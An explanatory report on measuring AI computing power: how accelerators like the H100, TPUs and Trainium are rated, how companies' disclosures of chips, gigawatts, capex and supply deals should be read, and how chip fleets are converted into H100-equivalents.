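# Measuring AI Computing Power: Comparing Chips, Counting Stocks and Forecasting Training Compute

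## What AI accelerators are and how computing power is counted

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies connect thousands of them in data centers to create AI models and run those models for customers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from). Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU (tensor processing unit), and Amazon has Trainium. Measuring the computing power of a company or the world requires first deciding what to count, because chips differ widely in speed and a single chip has several speed ratings, the highest more than a hundred times the lowest.

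### What the chip does

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, often billions of numbers arranged in large grids called matrices. To process a sentence or an image, a computer converts the input into numbers and multiplies them by one parameter matrix after another. It calculates each entry of the result by multiplying the numbers in a row of one matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of the other, then adding the products. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so a chip can do many at once, and accelerator designers devote much of the silicon to circuits that multiply and add in parallel.

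*How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, describes Google's TPU as basically a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. Nvidia's counterpart to that core is the Tensor Core, a circuit that multiplies blocks of numbers and accumulates the results. The main version of Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has 528 Tensor Cores (Nvidia, 2022).

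These circuits need a constant supply of numbers, most of which come from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in the same package as the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. A model with 200 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 400 gigabytes, so at least five H100s must share it. Accelerators therefore also have direct links to one another. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours over Nvidia's NVLink, compared with the 3,350 gigabytes per second it can read from its own memory. Google's TPU v5p connects more chips, though not at a higher speed per link, with up to 8,960 in one "pod". When memory or links cannot keep up, the arithmetic circuits sit idle, so two chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ a good deal in usefulness.

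Epoch AI, the research group behind most public estimates of AI computing power, defines an accelerator as the logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the board. This definition excludes host processors, network switches, storage, cooling and the building. Price and power figures depend on whether they include these other items, and "the cost of the chips" can be used either way.

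### Operations, and operations per second

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning an addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Amounts of computing work are measured in FLOP, and the rate at which a chip does that work is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Writers often confuse the two, partly because the spellings are so similar. Nvidia writes "teraFLOPS" for a rate, while many researchers write "FLOPs" for a plural total. The prefixes tera, peta and exa mean 10^12, 10^15 and 10^18. For operations on integers, the precise term is OP/s, although many people still say FLOP/s.

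*How To Scale Your Model* gives an example in which a computer multiplies a parameter matrix with 16,384 rows and 4,096 columns by a batch of inputs, each a list of 4,096 numbers. Each input requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 16,384 × 4,096 ≈ 134 million operations. A batch of 1,000 inputs requires 134 billion operations on any machine. At its peak rate of 394 trillion 8-bit operations per second, Google's TPU v5e would take about 0.34 milliseconds. An H100, at 1,979 trillion, would take about 0.07 milliseconds.

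The factor of 2 in that calculation is a convention. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts on computing power and AI forecasts, notes that some people count a multiplication and its addition as one operation and others count them as two, so two estimates can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

Totals for whole training runs work the same way at a larger scale. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second would do 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Ten thousand of them would do 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a day, and a thousand would reach the same total in ten days, at a tenth of the rate. Real workloads do less because no chip runs at its peak all the time. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilization.

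### Number formats, sparsity and the H100

A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, and that number limits how finely it can distinguish values. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns, while eight allow only 256. A floating-point format uses some bits for a number's scale (the exponent) and others for its digits (the mantissa), so designers must trade range against precision. Nvidia's H100 supports two versions of the 8-bit floating-point format, FP8. One has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and the other has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits.

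Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory, move faster between memory and circuits, and need smaller circuits to multiply them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) therefore gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits roughly doubles the rate of computation. The rule holds only for chips designed to process shorter numbers faster. In the specifications listed in *How To Scale Your Model*, Google's TPU v5p is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the older v3 and v4 run at the same speed at both.

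Using fewer bits per number makes calculations less accurate, and AI developers have spent a decade finding out how much accuracy they can give up. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Developers also mix formats within one model. The H100 has a feature that chooses between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic for each layer, so the real speed of a run may not match the chip's rated speed for either format.

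Sparsity can double a chip's rated speed again. If some of the numbers in a matrix are zero, their products are zero too and the chip can skip them. Nvidia's chips can do this when the zeros follow a regular pattern, and the company then rates them at twice the ordinary, or "dense", speed. An ordinary matrix does not have such a pattern, so the dense figure is safer for comparisons, but it is harder to find. Nvidia's specification page for the H100 lists the higher figures with an asterisk. According to the footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, these figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it.

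| Number format on the H100 (SXM version) | Printed rate, with sparsity | Dense rate |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, Nvidia's faster substitute for 32-bit numbers | 989 TFLOP/s | about 495 TFLOP/s |
| 16-bit (FP16 and BF16) | 1,979 TFLOP/s | about 989 TFLOP/s |
| 8-bit (FP8; INT8 in TOP/s) | 3,958 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |

The number 1,979 is both the chip's 16-bit rate with sparsity and its dense 8-bit rate, so a reader who sees it without a label cannot tell which is meant. Nvidia also rates the same chip at 34 TFLOP/s for 64-bit arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores. Scientific simulations use this kind of arithmetic, but AI hardly does.

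The table applies to the SXM version of the H100. Nvidia also sells the chip on a card for ordinary server slots, with lower ratings and a lower power limit, but the SXM version has become the yardstick for other chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated deliveries, expresses all its totals in H100-equivalents, based on dense 8-bit rates. Epoch AI says it chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The SXM version has a thermal design power of 700 watts, which is roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws about twice the sum of its chips' power ratings, once servers, networks and cooling are included.

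### From the designer to the user

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's accelerators. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPUs, but Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and orders the chips from the factory, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Amazon also works with outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip.

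Almost none of these companies makes its own chips. Nearly all orders go to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC joins it to the logic die. TSMC and the memory makers depend on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on silicon. Huawei is a partial exception. American export controls cut it off from TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain, though it used TSMC logic dies for years.

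Finished chips go into servers, and cloud companies buy most of the servers. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers; smaller firms that specialise in renting out accelerators are called "neoclouds". AI developers often rent chips rather than own them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the main user of two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, where You and colleagues estimated about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Amazon owns those chips. Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs. Nvidia reportedly rents much of the capacity for its own cloud service from Oracle and neoclouds, so the largest seller of AI chips seems to own rather few. A ranking of companies by chips owned will therefore look quite different from a ranking by chips used, and adding the two totals together counts the same hardware twice.

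Timing causes similar confusion. Shipments are the chips that a designer sells or delivers in a given period. The installed stock is all the chips delivered so far, minus those that have failed or gone out of service. A delivered chip may sit unused for weeks or months. In early January 2026, for example, You and colleagues could not confirm that a million chips were running at the Indiana campus, but they thought it very likely that Amazon had already obtained them.

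Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its cumulative totals. This omission probably matters little because sales have grown so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power designers ship each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. With steady growth at that pace, chips more than four years old would account for under 3% of all the computing power ever delivered.

Owners and tenants use the chips mostly for training and inference. In training, a developer runs a model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot. A training run ends, so its size is a total in FLOP, called the model's training compute. Inference continues for as long as customers use the model, so it is more natural to measure it as a rate. Google designs some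 TPUs, such as the v5e, mainly for inference, but most accelerators can do both jobs, so a count of a company's chips generally doesn't show how many of them train new models.

### What the counts are for

The choice of unit has its most direct legal effect in export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its rules rate chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the number format. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit width cancels out most of that advantage. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit (989 × 16) and 8-bit (1,979 × 8) formats.

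A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allowed case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, of licences to sell China chips with less than 21,000 TPP and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended controls that had concerned only buyers of chips to cover companies that rent access to them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters will need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s, and dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives nearly the same number.

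Several governments also attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a set number of FLOP. These thresholds apply to total compute regardless of hardware speed, so a developer can also reach them by using slower chips for longer.

Forecasters of AI progress need to know both how fast AI chips are and how many there are, because computing power is one of the main inputs to a new model and among the easier ones to measure. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to faster chips and 33% to longer runs. Datasheets list chip speeds, but the number of chips is much harder to find because the companies that sell them do not consistently publish it.

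## What companies disclose about their chips and purchases

Companies publish occasional chip counts, data center power capacity, capital expenditure, purchase commitments, revenue by line of business, and the terms of multi-year supply deals. None of these disclosures is a regular count of working chips, and outsiders check some of them far more closely than others.

### Who checks the figures

An independent auditor examines the annual accounts of every company listed in the United States. Quarterly accounts get a lighter review. These accounts cover finances, but executives give most chip counts and gigawatt figures elsewhere, in the text of press releases, on calls with investors, on stage or on social media.

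American securities law penalizes materially false statements to investors, so companies are unlikely to fabricate their disclosures outright. The law is more lenient toward forecasts that come with a warning, and earnings calls routinely open with one. At the start of Nvidia's August 2026 call, transcribed in FactSet's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the head of investor relations warned that results might "differ materially" and said the company assumed no obligation to update its statements.

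Figures given in speeches are less exact. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference audience to expect $500 billion of revenue from two generations of chips. According to *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* (Zuhair, 2025), Nvidia's finance team later clarified the claim, and the true figure for the following five quarters was lower. Second-hand reports also introduce errors. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) gives Huang's figure for older Hopper chips as "four billion" instead of four million, and FactSet's transcript has "$1.5 million NVIDIA GPUs" where the speaker must have meant 1.5 million GPUs.

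### Chip counts

At the same October 2025 event, Nvidia showed a slide with six million Blackwell GPUs shipped so far and 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs expected by the end of 2026, excluding China. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100, and Rubin comes next. A Blackwell GPU, as customers install it, is usually a package with two logic dies, while a Hopper GPU has only one. Epoch AI concludes that Huang was counting dies, so the six million were three million packages. Its own sales model gives a broadly similar 2.5 million. Counted in packages, Blackwell was still behind the four million Hopper GPUs Huang reported, although the slide's six million would suggest it had already overtaken them.

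Nvidia had announced this way of counting seven months earlier. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap* reports that Huang apologised on stage for the change, under which a rack with 72 Rubin packages would be called NVL144, although Nvidia called the equivalent Blackwell rack NVL72. Nvidia's slides from that event (Nvidia, 2025) list 85,000 "GPU dies" for a 100-megawatt site with 600 Blackwell racks. Those racks hold 43,200 packages, about half of 85,000, so the label "dies" is accurate. Nvidia has since gone back to the name NVL72 for the Rubin rack, and its product page lists 40,000 "Rubin GPUs" for a site of the same power. The drop from 85,000 to 40,000 comes almost entirely from counting packages instead of dies.

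In its results of February 2026, Amazon (2026) described its Trainium2 chip as "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". "Landed" is not an accounting term. Epoch AI thinks it could mean delivered or running, and that "fully subscribed" suggests running. The date of the count is also uncertain, because the sentence is outside the quarterly accounts and probably describes early February rather than 31 December. If the figure counts only running chips, Amazon had taken delivery of more than 1.4 million, but some of them may have arrived after the year ended. Epoch AI estimates that 1.4 million were delivered by the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10%.

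On the earnings call Amazon said "over 1.4 million", so the number is also a minimum. It is probably close to the actual total, but other disclosed minimums are not. The same release lists "500,000+" Trainium2 chips for Project Rainier, the group of data centers Amazon built for Anthropic. Amazon had given almost the same number in October, and Epoch AI estimates that about a million were online at Rainier's two main sites by the end of the year.

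In April, Amazon (2026) reported that it had added more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, over half of them Trainium. The computing power this total represents depends heavily on the mix of chips, because a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed and a Blackwell GPU has more than twice an H100's.

Companies could solve this problem by converting all their chips into one unit before publishing, if they explained how they did it. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg posted that Meta would have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, and almost 600,000 "H100 equivalents" including its other GPUs. He didn't explain how he calculated the equivalents. An A100, the generation before the H100, has a little under a third of the H100's peak speed but about 60% of its memory bandwidth. If the other 250,000 or so equivalents were all A100s, they would be roughly 800,000 chips if converted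 by peak speed, or 400,000 if converted by memory bandwidth.

### Gigawatts

Since 2025 developers have announced their largest deals mostly in gigawatts. A gigawatt figure measures how much electricity the equipment or site can draw, and it is often unclear from the announcements whether that covers only the computers or also cooling and other losses. The figure can also include a lot of non-AI hardware. In October 2025 Amazon reported that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in 12 months, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, linked this to demand for both AI and "core infrastructure". CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* adds that he defined capacity as power, data centers and chips together. Amazon's figure therefore covers more than grid connections, but it doesn't separate AI clusters from ordinary web servers.

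OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its capacity in gigawatts rose between nine and ten times over those two years, but Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about 17 times, because newer chips do more work per watt.

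Measuring computing capacity in gigawatts instead of chips understates a developer's growth. Developers probably do it mainly because their deals now outlast the chips, while a site's power supply stays the same. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers "current and future generations" of Trainium, and nobody can yet say how many chips of an unfinished design will fit in a given building. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August 2026 that a site in Ohio, where OpenAI will use an initial 4.25 gigawatts, could go through several generations of hardware in 20 years.

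Power and buildings also take longer to get than chips. Huang said that land, power and building shells are "often two to three years out", SiliconANGLE reported, so a developer has to reserve them before it can sensibly order chips. Measuring in gigawatts also lets a company add up the capacity it rents from Nvidia's customers and from Google's and Amazon's clouds. Gigawatt figures don't include prices, which the companies involved may prefer.

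Nvidia also uses gigawatts to estimate potential sales. Kress put its revenue opportunity per gigawatt at about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for the Rubin generation. The Rubin figure includes general-purpose processors, networking and a separate type of inference chip, so the increase comes partly from Nvidia selling more of the equipment in each data center. Nvidia's figures for chips per gigawatt are also approximate. Kress's 1.5 million GPUs for the Ohio site work out to about 350,000 per gigawatt, while Nvidia's product page implies 400,000.

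### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on assets it will use for years. It is among the least specific of these figures but also among the most reliable, because it comes from the cash-flow statement, which auditors check annually.

A company's spending for one year can be totaled in several ways. Amazon spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment in 2025. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gives the total as $128.3 billion, which subtracts $3.5 billion from property sales and incentives. Neither figure includes the $19.9 billion of assets that Amazon took on under operating leases or the $2.9 billion of property and equipment under finance leases. The amount of property and equipment that Amazon had acquired but not yet paid for also rose by $10.2 billion. Some of these assets were warehouses and delivery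 equipment. In February, Jassy announced a plan to invest about $200 billion in 2026, citing AI, chips, robotics and satellites, and in July he raised it to $220 billion.

Dividing a company's total spending by the price of a chip can badly misstate how many chips it bought. Amazon's April release covers spending and chips over roughly the same 12 months. The difference between operating cash flow and free cash flow implies net purchases of $147.3 billion, and Amazon received about 2.1 million AI chips. Dividing that spending by a plausible Nvidia price of $40,000 would give 3.7 million chips and would treat them all as Nvidia's.

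Most of the spending clearly went on things other than accelerators. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Suppose exactly half of the 2.1 million chips were Trainium at that cost, and the rest were Nvidia's GB300 at $49,000, the top of Epoch AI's price range. The chips would then have cost about $56 billion, or 38% of the spending. Newer Trainium chips may cost more, and this estimate excludes servers and networks.

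Growth in capex also doesn't translate directly into growth in chips. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026) imply net purchases of $210.7 billion over 12 months, 43% more than in the year to March. D'Innocenzio reports that Jassy said on the earnings call that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That would be some 2.25 million a year, only 7% more than the number landed in the year to March. His figure is a rough indication of the current pace. Newer chips are also faster and more expensive, and companies pay for buildings long before they fill them.

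A company that rents most of its computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, may report little capex for them. Some capex forecasts come from a supplier rather than the company that will do the spending. Kress, speaking for the hyperscalers' supplier, expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is money that a company has promised under contract but not yet paid. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in late October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects to pay $69 billion of this by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following fiscal year.

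This is good evidence that Nvidia plans to make many more chips, but it does not show how many. Nvidia attributed most of the latest increase to multi-year memory contracts, and Kress had already told investors that memory prices were rising faster than the company expected. The number of chips may therefore grow much less than the tripling in dollars suggests.

Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), a German report on the same accounts, lists $518 billion in Nvidia commitments, including $102 billion for cloud services and data center leases. Nvidia's own cloud runs mostly on chips that it has sold and rented back, so the $102 billion does not represent an equal amount of additional hardware.

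### Revenue by line of business

Nvidia's revenue shows what customers have bought. Unlike capex, it is reported by the seller, whose business is mostly AI chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data center business took in $107.6 billion, including $60.1 billion from hyperscalers. This revenue also includes network equipment. Until late 2025, Nvidia reported "compute" and "networking" separately, and compute made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. Compute revenue covers general-purpose processors, some software and cloud rentals as well as GPUs.

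Nvidia's labels are easy to mix up. For the same quarter, it reported $106 billion for a segment called "Compute & Networking", which comes from a different way of dividing its sales and is not part of the $107.6 billion. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so the third quarter of "fiscal 2027" falls entirely in 2026.

Broadcom, which arranges production of Google's TPUs, reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2025 fiscal year. Its managers attributed around 65% of that to custom accelerators, but they do not publish each customer's share, so outsiders have to estimate how much came from Google.

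Amazon prefers to report an annual "run rate", which scales up recent revenue to a full year. In February it put the combined run rate of Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose processor, at over $10 billion. In April it reported over $20 billion, but that figure also included Nitro, a line of chips that handle tasks such as networking inside Amazon's servers. Some of the apparent doubling could come from adding Nitro.

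### From a letter of intent to running chips

Multi-year supply deals have the largest figures but are the weakest evidence of how much hardware exists. A deal can begin as a letter of intent, which sets out what two companies hope to agree on and usually doesn't require either to buy anything. A definitive agreement is binding, but often has conditions. The buyer then orders particular products, which are shipped, installed in powered racks, and finally put into operation.

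Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which combines Rubin GPUs with Vera processors, moved quickly from orders to use in 2026. In August Kress reported purchase orders from every major hyperscaler and the first production shipments. Revenue from the system reached nearly $20 billion by late October. Nvidia said its hyperscale customers took about a month to bring the systems into production, half as long as with Blackwell. That figure is Nvidia's own and covers its best-equipped customers. The wait between Nvidia's sale and a chip's first real work can also be longer because many chips go first to firms such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers.

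Most of the big gigawatt deals were nowhere near that stage when the companies announced them.

| Companies and date of the announcement or report | Amount | Stage and terms at that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Nvidia, September 2025 | at least 10 GW | letter of intent |
| OpenAI and AMD, October 2025 | 6 GW | agreement; first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI and Broadcom, October 2025 | 10 GW | term sheet; completion due by the end of 2029 |
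| Anthropic and Google, October 2025 | up to 1 million TPUs | agreement with a ceiling; over 1 GW due in 2026 |
| Anthropic and Amazon, April 2026 | up to 5 GW | agreement with a ceiling; current and future chips |
| OpenAI and Amazon, April 2026 | about 2 GW | commitment to use capacity from 2027 |
| Amazon and Nvidia, August 2026 | 2 million more GPUs | deployment over about two years |

OpenAI's three deals from the autumn of 2025 add up to 26 gigawatts, almost 14 times the capacity it had at the end of that year.

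"Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so Anthropic's "up to" five gigawatts from Amazon is not obviously worth more than OpenAI's two, which Amazon describes as a commitment. "At least" sets a minimum, but neither side has to deliver it when the phrase appears in a letter of intent. Later statements also tend to omit such qualifications. Two months after the letter with OpenAI, Nvidia (2025) listed the deal among the quarter's highlights as a "strategic partnership" to deploy at least 10 gigawatts, without mentioning a letter. By August 2026, Kress was putting OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, a total that includes contracts OpenAI has yet to sign as well as those already signed.

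Several suppliers have also promised money or shares to their own customers, usually in stages. In the September letter, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt went into use. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a set price. The first part vests, meaning OpenAI can use it, when the first gigawatt is deployed. The rest vests as purchases grow to six gigawatts, and vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach certain targets. The vesting of a large block of shares should show up in AMD's accounts, so outsiders can watch for it even if nobody announces how many chips are running.

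Nvidia has committed up to $105 billion of credit support for the Ohio site, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* (2026). This support backs the project's finances and is neither a purchase of chips nor a payment to OpenAI. Kress also told investors on the August call that new partnerships with six investment firms "will raise over $500 billion" for AI infrastructure. In its written results, Nvidia described the same $500 billion as "subject to definitive agreements".

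## Converting different chips into H100-equivalents

Amazon's Trainium2 has about a quarter of the peak speed of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, so the two companies' chip counts need a common unit before they can be added. Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), a calculation readers can repeat using published chip speeds. Repeating it is often the quickest way to find out why two published totals differ.

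### The formula and the ratios

As Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, the group divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For a mixed fleet, it adds up the results for all the chip types:

H100e = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak dense 8-bit rate) ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s

Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a chip's 8-bit rate is its rating for floating-point numbers (FP8) or integers (INT8), whichever is higher. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate.

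The rates in the table below come mainly from two sources. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, lists Nvidia's rates for the H20, the H200 and the Blackwell systems. Most of the other rates are calculated from Epoch AI's sales table, which gives both the number of chips and their total H100e. For the first quarter of 2024, for instance, Epoch AI counts 34,445 of AMD's MI300X chips as 45,514 H100e, which is 1.32 H100e per chip, or about 2,615 TFLOP/s.

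| Chip | Designer | Peak dense 8-bit rate (TFLOP/s or TOP/s) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 624 | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 296 | 0.15 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| B200 and B300 in eight-GPU servers | Nvidia | 4,500 | 2.27 |
| GB200 and GB300 | Nvidia | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| MI300X | AMD | 2,615 | 1.32 |
| TPU v4 | Google | 275 | 0.14 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 393 | 0.20 |
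| TPU v6e | Google | 1,836 | 0.93 |
| TPU v7 | Google | about 4,600 | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | about 1,300 | 0.66 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 560 to 800, depending on version | about 0.35 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 1,530, inferred | 0.77 |
| Siyuan 590 | Cambricon | 512, with conflicting reports | 0.26 |

Google's TPUs range from 0.14 to 2.3 H100-equivalents each, so converting a count of them requires knowing the versions. The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell GPUs in systems that also contain Nvidia's own CPUs, and Nvidia rates each GPU about 10% higher there than in an ordinary server. The H200 is rated 1.00, the same as the H100, because, as Lockwood points out in his technical notes on these GPUs, it has the same arithmetic speed and differs in its memory, which the formula ignores.

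Even Epoch AI's own ratios vary slightly. It puts the Trainium2 at about 66% of an H100 in its methodology, but the figures in its sales table work out to 67.4%. For 1.4 million chips, the difference is about 20,000 H100e, far smaller than the uncertainty in the chip count.

The table only covers chips through 2025. Broadcom has since begun production shipments of Google's TPU 8i, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the chip's performance was comparable to or better than that of Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. His comparison doesn't give a conversion ratio, because "performance" could mean almost anything here. On its research page *AI chips*, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to roughly two million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. Shipped compute had doubled from the previous quarter while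 the number of chips rose about 65%, so the previous quarter's average was about 2.1. The newer average is above the TPU v7's 2.3, so unless rounding explains the gap, the shipments already included a faster chip.

### A worked example with three kinds of chip

By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China, counting each two-die package as one GPU. Amazon reported 1.4 million Trainium2 chips a few months later. The dates differ slightly, and these figures leave out TPUs and several other chip families, so their sum is an example of the conversion, not an estimate of the world's stock.

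| Chips | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.0 million | 1.00 | 4.0 million |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | about 2.5 | 7.5 million |
| Trainium2 | 1.4 million | 0.66 | 0.9 million |
| All | 8.4 million | | 12.4 million |

The total in H100-equivalents is 48% higher than the number of chips, and the shares change even more. Blackwell has 36% of the chips and 60% of the computing power, while Trainium2 has 17% of the chips and 7% of the computing power.

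Most of the possible errors in this sum involve Blackwell. For example, multiplying the six million dies on Nvidia's slide by the ratio for a whole package would give 15 million H100e for Blackwell and a fleet total of 19.9 million, which is 60% too high.

The choice between Blackwell's two ratings has a smaller effect. IFP assumes an average of 4,500 TFLOP/s for all Blackwell GPUs, the rating for ordinary servers. Using that figure lowers the fleet total by 0.7 million H100e, to about 11.7 million, a reduction equal to three-quarters of what all the Trainium2 chips contribute. The higher rating is probably more accurate, since Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's 72-GPU racks are by far the most popular way to install Blackwell.

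IFP's own inventory is a useful check. IFP estimates that at the end of 2025 there were 3.56 million H100-class chips (including the H800, a version for China), 1.46 million H20s and 3.1 million Blackwells. Together they can do 21.43 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, or 10.8 million H100e. Counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e raises the total to 11.5 million. This matches the total for the Nvidia chips in the example above, but partly by luck, because IFP counts fewer Hoppers and includes chips sold to China.

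A plain chip count can be badly misleading. H20s make up 18% of the chips in IFP's inventory but only 2% of its computing power. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and made its arithmetic much slower to comply with American export controls.

### The same chips at 16 and 4 bits

Most chips, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so their value in H100-equivalents is the same in both formats. An A100 is worth 0.32 of an H100 in either format, and the example fleet comes to about 12.4 million H100e at 16 bits as well.

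Using a different number format for each chip can inflate the speed ratio between them. Nvidia advertised the H100's Tensor Cores as up to six times as fast as the A100's, but that figure compares 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. With 8-bit numbers on both, the H100 is about 3.2 times as fast.

Google's TPU v4 is an exception to the doubling rule. Its peak is 275 trillion operations per second at both 8 and 16 bits, which is 0.14 times the H100's 8-bit rate and 0.28 times its 16-bit rate of 989 trillion. Epoch AI uses the lower ratio, which is right for a developer who works in 8 bits. A developer who trains in 16 bits would get twice as much computing power from a TPU v4 as its H100e rating implies. According to IFP, most models in 2025 still used 16-bit training.

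That objection to the 8-bit standard is fair, but it hardly affects today's totals. Epoch AI's sales table lists about 260,000 TPU v4s since late 2022, which count as 36,000 H100e at 8 bits. Counting them at 16 bits would add another 36,000 H100e to a world stock that had already passed 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The choice would matter a great deal to someone studying Google's computing power in 2022.

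The H100 has the same rate in both 8-bit formats, INT8 and FP8, but the B300's INT8 rate is far below its FP8 rate. An analyst who compared the two chips by their integer ratings, often listed as "TOPS", would therefore wrongly conclude that the B300 is much weaker. Epoch AI avoids this error by using the higher of the two 8-bit ratings. It also reports that the B300 alone accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling by early 2026, a share that would make no sense if calculated from the INT8 rate.

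Four-bit arithmetic changes the ratios far more. Hopper chips have no circuits for it, so they can run no faster than their 8-bit rate of 1,979 TFLOP/s. IFP lists the GB200 at 10,000 TFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and the GB300 at 15,000. On that basis, a GB200 is worth 5.1 H100s and a GB300 is worth 7.6, although the GB200 and GB300 are equal at 8 bits. IFP notes that Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips don't support 4-bit training, so their ratios wouldn't change.

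Measuring the example fleet at 4 bits raises its total from 12.4 million H100e to about 23 million. The three million Blackwells account for about 18 million of that. Both figures assume that about 37% of the Blackwells are B300s, the share Epoch AI's sales model implies for Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025. Trainium2's share of the fleet falls from 7% to 4%.

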